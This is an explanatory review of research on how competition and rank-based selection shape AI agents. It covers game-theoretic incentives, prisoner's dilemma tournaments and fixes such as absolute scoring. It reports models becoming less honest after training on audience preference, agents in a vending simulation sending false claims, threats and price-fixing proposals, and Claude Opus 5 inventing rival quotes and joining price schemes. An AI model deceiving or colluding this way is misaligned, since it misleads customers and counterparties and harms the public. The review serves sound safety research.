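Selecting agents by rank can favour risky methods even when no agent can affect another's score. Suppose that N agents work separately and the developer copies only the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. A safe method always earns 3 points. A risky one earns 10 points 20 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2. If all the others play safe, an agent that gambles has a 20 per cent chance of being copied, compared with 1/N if it also plays safe. Gambling therefore gives it a better chance when there are more than five agents, although it earns less on average.

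As the field grows, an agent gains less from hurting a rival and more from taking risks. With 100 agents, hurting one rival gains it almost nothing, but the gamble, which fails four times in five, makes it 20 times as likely to come first. But if the developer copies the top half of the agents, the gamble is a bad choice.

Oesterheld notes that forecasting contests have the same problem. Forecasters who want to win a ranked contest often have a reason to misreport their predictions, because they want a more variable score, or sometimes a less variable one.

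### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

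In rejection fine-tuning, the simpler of the two training methods, the model learned only from the message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person thought of both messages. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then checked messages about items the models had not trained on. The table gives the percentage GPT-4o flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
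|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
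| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The problem behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter after text feedback, even though the training made its posts more popular. After text feedback, one post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention.

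The percentage increases in El and Zou's abstract look larger than the changes behind them. The 14 per cent rise they report in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. They pair it with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose much more, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

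The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent.

This is evidence that training on an audience's choices can make a model less honest, but not that it makes a model spiteful. Both messages in each contest came from the same model and promoted the same product, candidate or story, so neither could harm a rival. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on an absolute measure such as units sold. A false claim that wins a vote against another pitch would probably also raise sales without a competing pitch, so we can't tell from their results how much of the dishonesty came from training on comparisons.

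### Do language models play for points or for the lead?

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to divide points between themselves and another model. Each model chose one of four options, was told that it was ahead or behind, and could change its choice. It was then told what the other model had supposedly chosen and could change again. The table shows one of the three sets of options. The last column gives the weight a model would have to put on the other's score for each option to be its best choice.

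| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 1/6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | +3 | between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | +4 | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | +5 | above 3/4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B. Llama 4 Maverick started with moderate choices, then moved to ones that sharply lowered the other model's score, even when they lowered its own. With a different set of options, a Qwen model gave up four points to reduce the other model's score after seeing an aggressive choice. Grok 3 mini mostly tried to earn points for itself.

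Ramamoorthy and colleagues' labels aren't always reliable. They present an answer from GPT-5 mini as an example of reasoning without envy, but the model chose 4 points for itself and 2 for the other player over 5 and 7 because that kept it ahead. Giving up a point to get ahead is envy as Axelrod defined it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same choice and called it a positive-sum outcome, although it reduced the joint score from 12 to 6. A model that only wanted to avoid falling behind would make the same choice, so the choice doesn't show a wish to win.

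The prompts described a 100-point evaluation and told the models where they stood, which invites comparison. The other model's moves were invented, and no later rounds depended on a model's choice. The study therefore shows how some models from 2025 responded to a competitive framing. It did not train any of them, so it cannot show that training in competition made them respond this way.

A different framing produced the opposite behaviour. For *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), researchers told models to maximise their own return over several rounds and explained that the game was not zero-sum. In a network-sharing game and a market where firms choose their output, the models tended to cooperate and raise the total return instead of settling on the outcome where each does best given what the others do. According to the paper, the results depend on the prompt and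 the model.

Cooperation between firms can hurt their customers. In the two-firm market described earlier, firms charge 55 if they maximise their joint profit, 40 if each maximises its own profit, and 10 if each tries to stay ahead of the other. Customers in this market would do best with agents that care about relative profit.

Models can also get the same objective with different advice on how to pursue it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes repeated games in which players can read one another's programs. Its three prompts all gave the model the objective of maximising its final score, but one encouraged cooperation and another allowed deception. None made finishing ahead the objective, so such a design cannot separate a preference for points from a preference for winning.

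### Language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which were then turned into programs. For each model and each style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The table gives average points per round in matches of 1,000 rounds, for strategies written with the basic prompt.

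| Strategies | Against aggressive ones | Against cooperative ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o, cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, aggressive | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperative | 1.41 | 2.99 |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat its cooperative ones by an average of 2.09 to 1.55, but cooperative strategies earn 3.00 with one another. At these averages, a lone aggressor beats a single cooperator but comes last in a field with two or more, because the cooperators also play each other. In a large population, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies have higher totals than its aggressive ones if they make up more than about 22 per cent of the players. For Claude's strategies, the threshold is about 9 per cent.

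This result changed when the prompt required GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies. The cooperative strategies then scored more than the aggressive ones against both kinds of opponent. By those averages, cooperators would have the higher total in any mixed field of three or more.

Willis and colleagues also simulated selection by copying players in proportion to their total points and removing others at random until one attitude was left. In their example run, a population of 12 that began with eight aggressive players became entirely aggressive after 29 steps, so selection on points can still favour aggression if there are too few cooperators at the start.

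Claude's strategies often checked whether they were ahead of the opponent, and GPT-4o's did not. Yet Claude's aggressive strategies outscored its cooperative ones by only 0.01 points a round, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o's. Whether a strategy compares scores is therefore a poor sign of how much it will exploit others. A strategy may also compare scores to avoid being exploited, as Lahno's Moderate Envy does.

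Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 established strategies and Axelrod's payoffs. Matches lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They concluded that the models did as well as tit-for-tat or better. However, they plot results as wins and lead over the opponent. Tit-for-tat can never score above zero on either, so a model could easily beat it on both and still earn fewer points.

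Their comparison with people is weaker still. It involved ten participants, and the text is inconsistent about whether people or models adapted faster. The results table lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the models and a cooperation rate of 81.4 per cent. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points a move.

The same selection rule can also affect models differently. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which groups of agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Agents based on GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those based on Gemini were often below 60 per cent. The agents' initial tendencies mattered at least as much as the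 selection.

### Competing businesses

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, has several AI agents, usually four, run rival vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, sets its own prices, buys stock and can email the others. The agents compete for the same customers, but each is scored on its own profit, not its rank.

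*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulated years, involving 13 models. It counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices, manipulation or a false factual claim. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

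Li and colleagues classed about 325 of the emails, or 12.6 per cent, as misaligned. Such emails appeared in every simulated year, and false claims were the most common kind. The agents were instructed to run a profitable business, and the instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when it was low on stock. Li and colleagues do not claim that these associations are causal.

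These results are evidence against the idea that scoring agents by their own profit is enough to keep them honest. They provide less evidence about spite, because agents that fix prices are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, and an agent can lie to raise its profit without wishing to harm the recipient. The classification also has no category for giving up profit to hurt a rival.

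Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models were more likely to exploit weaker ones, and a model's performance did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. They measured performance by the profit each model made running a business alone, so the finding does not show whether dishonesty was profitable in competition.

Andon Labs also tested Claude Opus 5 in the Arena. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and joined or proposed schemes to coordinate prices. It then broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It recognised that price-fixing could be illegal, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Breaking a price truce is a defection against the other sellers, but it usually helps customers. The number of broken truces is therefore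 a better measure of an agent's reliability as a partner than of the harm it causes.

### Could selection breed spite?

Hammond and colleagues argue that traits such as vengefulness, deception and spite, which evolution plausibly favoured in people, could also arise in AI systems. This could happen, for example, if developers select systems by their performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss becomes another's gain. They say it is largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

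*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, treats spite as a motive. It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. Such an agent would mind a destructive conflict less, because it values the other side's losses, and it would be harder to bargain with.

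The Center describes four ways that training might produce this motive:

- Spite can work as a commitment. If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they may give in to it, as the spiteful fisher's neighbour did in Alger's example.
- If training keeps only the highest-scoring agent in a group, hurting the others directly raises its chance of being kept.
- A model that learns from people may copy their habit of retaliating when it does them no good.
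- An agent may apply a useful lesson too widely, for example by turning measured punishment into a general taste for revenge.

Comparative selection opens the second route, and the 1/(N − 1) weight supports part of it, because ranking does reward harmful acts in small leagues. That doesn't mean an agent will come to value harm for its own sake. An agent that understands the scoring could hurt rivals only when its rank depends on it. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the goals an AI system ends up with relate to its training environments.

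The experiments on language models provide more evidence about how agents behave than about why. Some models in Ramamoorthy and colleagues' study accepted a loss to reduce another's score, though no one had selected them for doing so. El and Zou did select on comparison and found dishonesty, but spite was impossible in their setting. Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents stayed cooperative under selection. These studies used different agents and games, so they cannot replace a direct test, which would train the same agents in the same shared environment and change only whether reward depends on points or on rank.

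Competition also has benefits. Competing agents expose one another's weaknesses and so create new challenges for one another. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2019) in which agents learned to use tools in sophisticated ways by playing hide-and-seek. But they worry that this process could keep producing capabilities that nobody planned. Some safety methods also use competition. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the flaws in each side's argument.

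### Changing the score or the partners

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest selecting agents by absolute rather than relative performance when the agents interact. This removes the 1/(N − 1) weight, which matters most in small leagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, programs trained on their own points learned to cooperate with strong opponents but also to exploit weak ones. The emails in Li and colleagues' study show that scoring by profit doesn't prevent lying either.

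Oesterheld proposes a way to keep the ranking. The organiser divides the entrants into two groups, matches each entrant only with members of the other group, and ranks it only within its own. Entrants never play those they are ranked against, so lowering an opponent's score doesn't improve their rank. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes the scores less precise. Outsiders might also merge the two rankings and restore the incentive to lower opponents' scores, though a developer can avoid this by keeping the results private. The scheme fails if members of the same group still share an environment.

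Another proposal is to reward each agent partly for the other's points. Say an agent's reward in Axelrod's game is its own points plus μ times its opponent's. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + 3μ and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is better when μ is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5μ and defecting earns 1 + μ, so cooperating is better when μ is above 1/4. An agent trained on the full joint score (μ = 1) would always cooperate.

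Training agents on their joint score solves the dilemma between two such agents, but it makes each of them easy to exploit. Against a player who always defects, an agent trained this way keeps cooperating and earns nothing, because the pair gets 5 points a round that way and only 2 if both defect. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers raise a similar concern about reducing spite, because rivals may offer worse terms to an agent they believe won't retaliate. They expect the effect to be small, partly because other agents may not be able to tell how spiteful an agent is. In a market, training sellers on their joint score rewards price-fixing.

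Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against varied partners, including hostile ones, because an agent that does well with others like itself may fail with unfamiliar ones. Willis and colleagues entered their strategies in a tournament with 11 standard programs, including tit-for-tat and RANDOM, and repeated it 200 times. The cooperative and neutral strategies did well, and the aggressive ones did badly. In one tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a RANDOM player returned at every phase so that the population could not settle into a fixed pattern.

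Cooperation in a population can hide how harshly its members would punish a defection. Center on Long-Term Risk researchers point out that if agents cooperate because each would retaliate forever, none ever has to, so training never corrects the excessively harsh strategy. Two agents that would retaliate permanently score 600 each over 200 moves, the same as two that use tit-for-tat.

A partner that cooperates on every move except the second would distinguish tit-for-tat from permanent retaliation. Tit-for-tat retaliates once, and both players finish with 599 points. Against permanent retaliation, the partner finishes with 8 points and the agent with 993. A tester who looked only at the agent's points would prefer permanent retaliation, so the test works only if the tester also records the partner's points.
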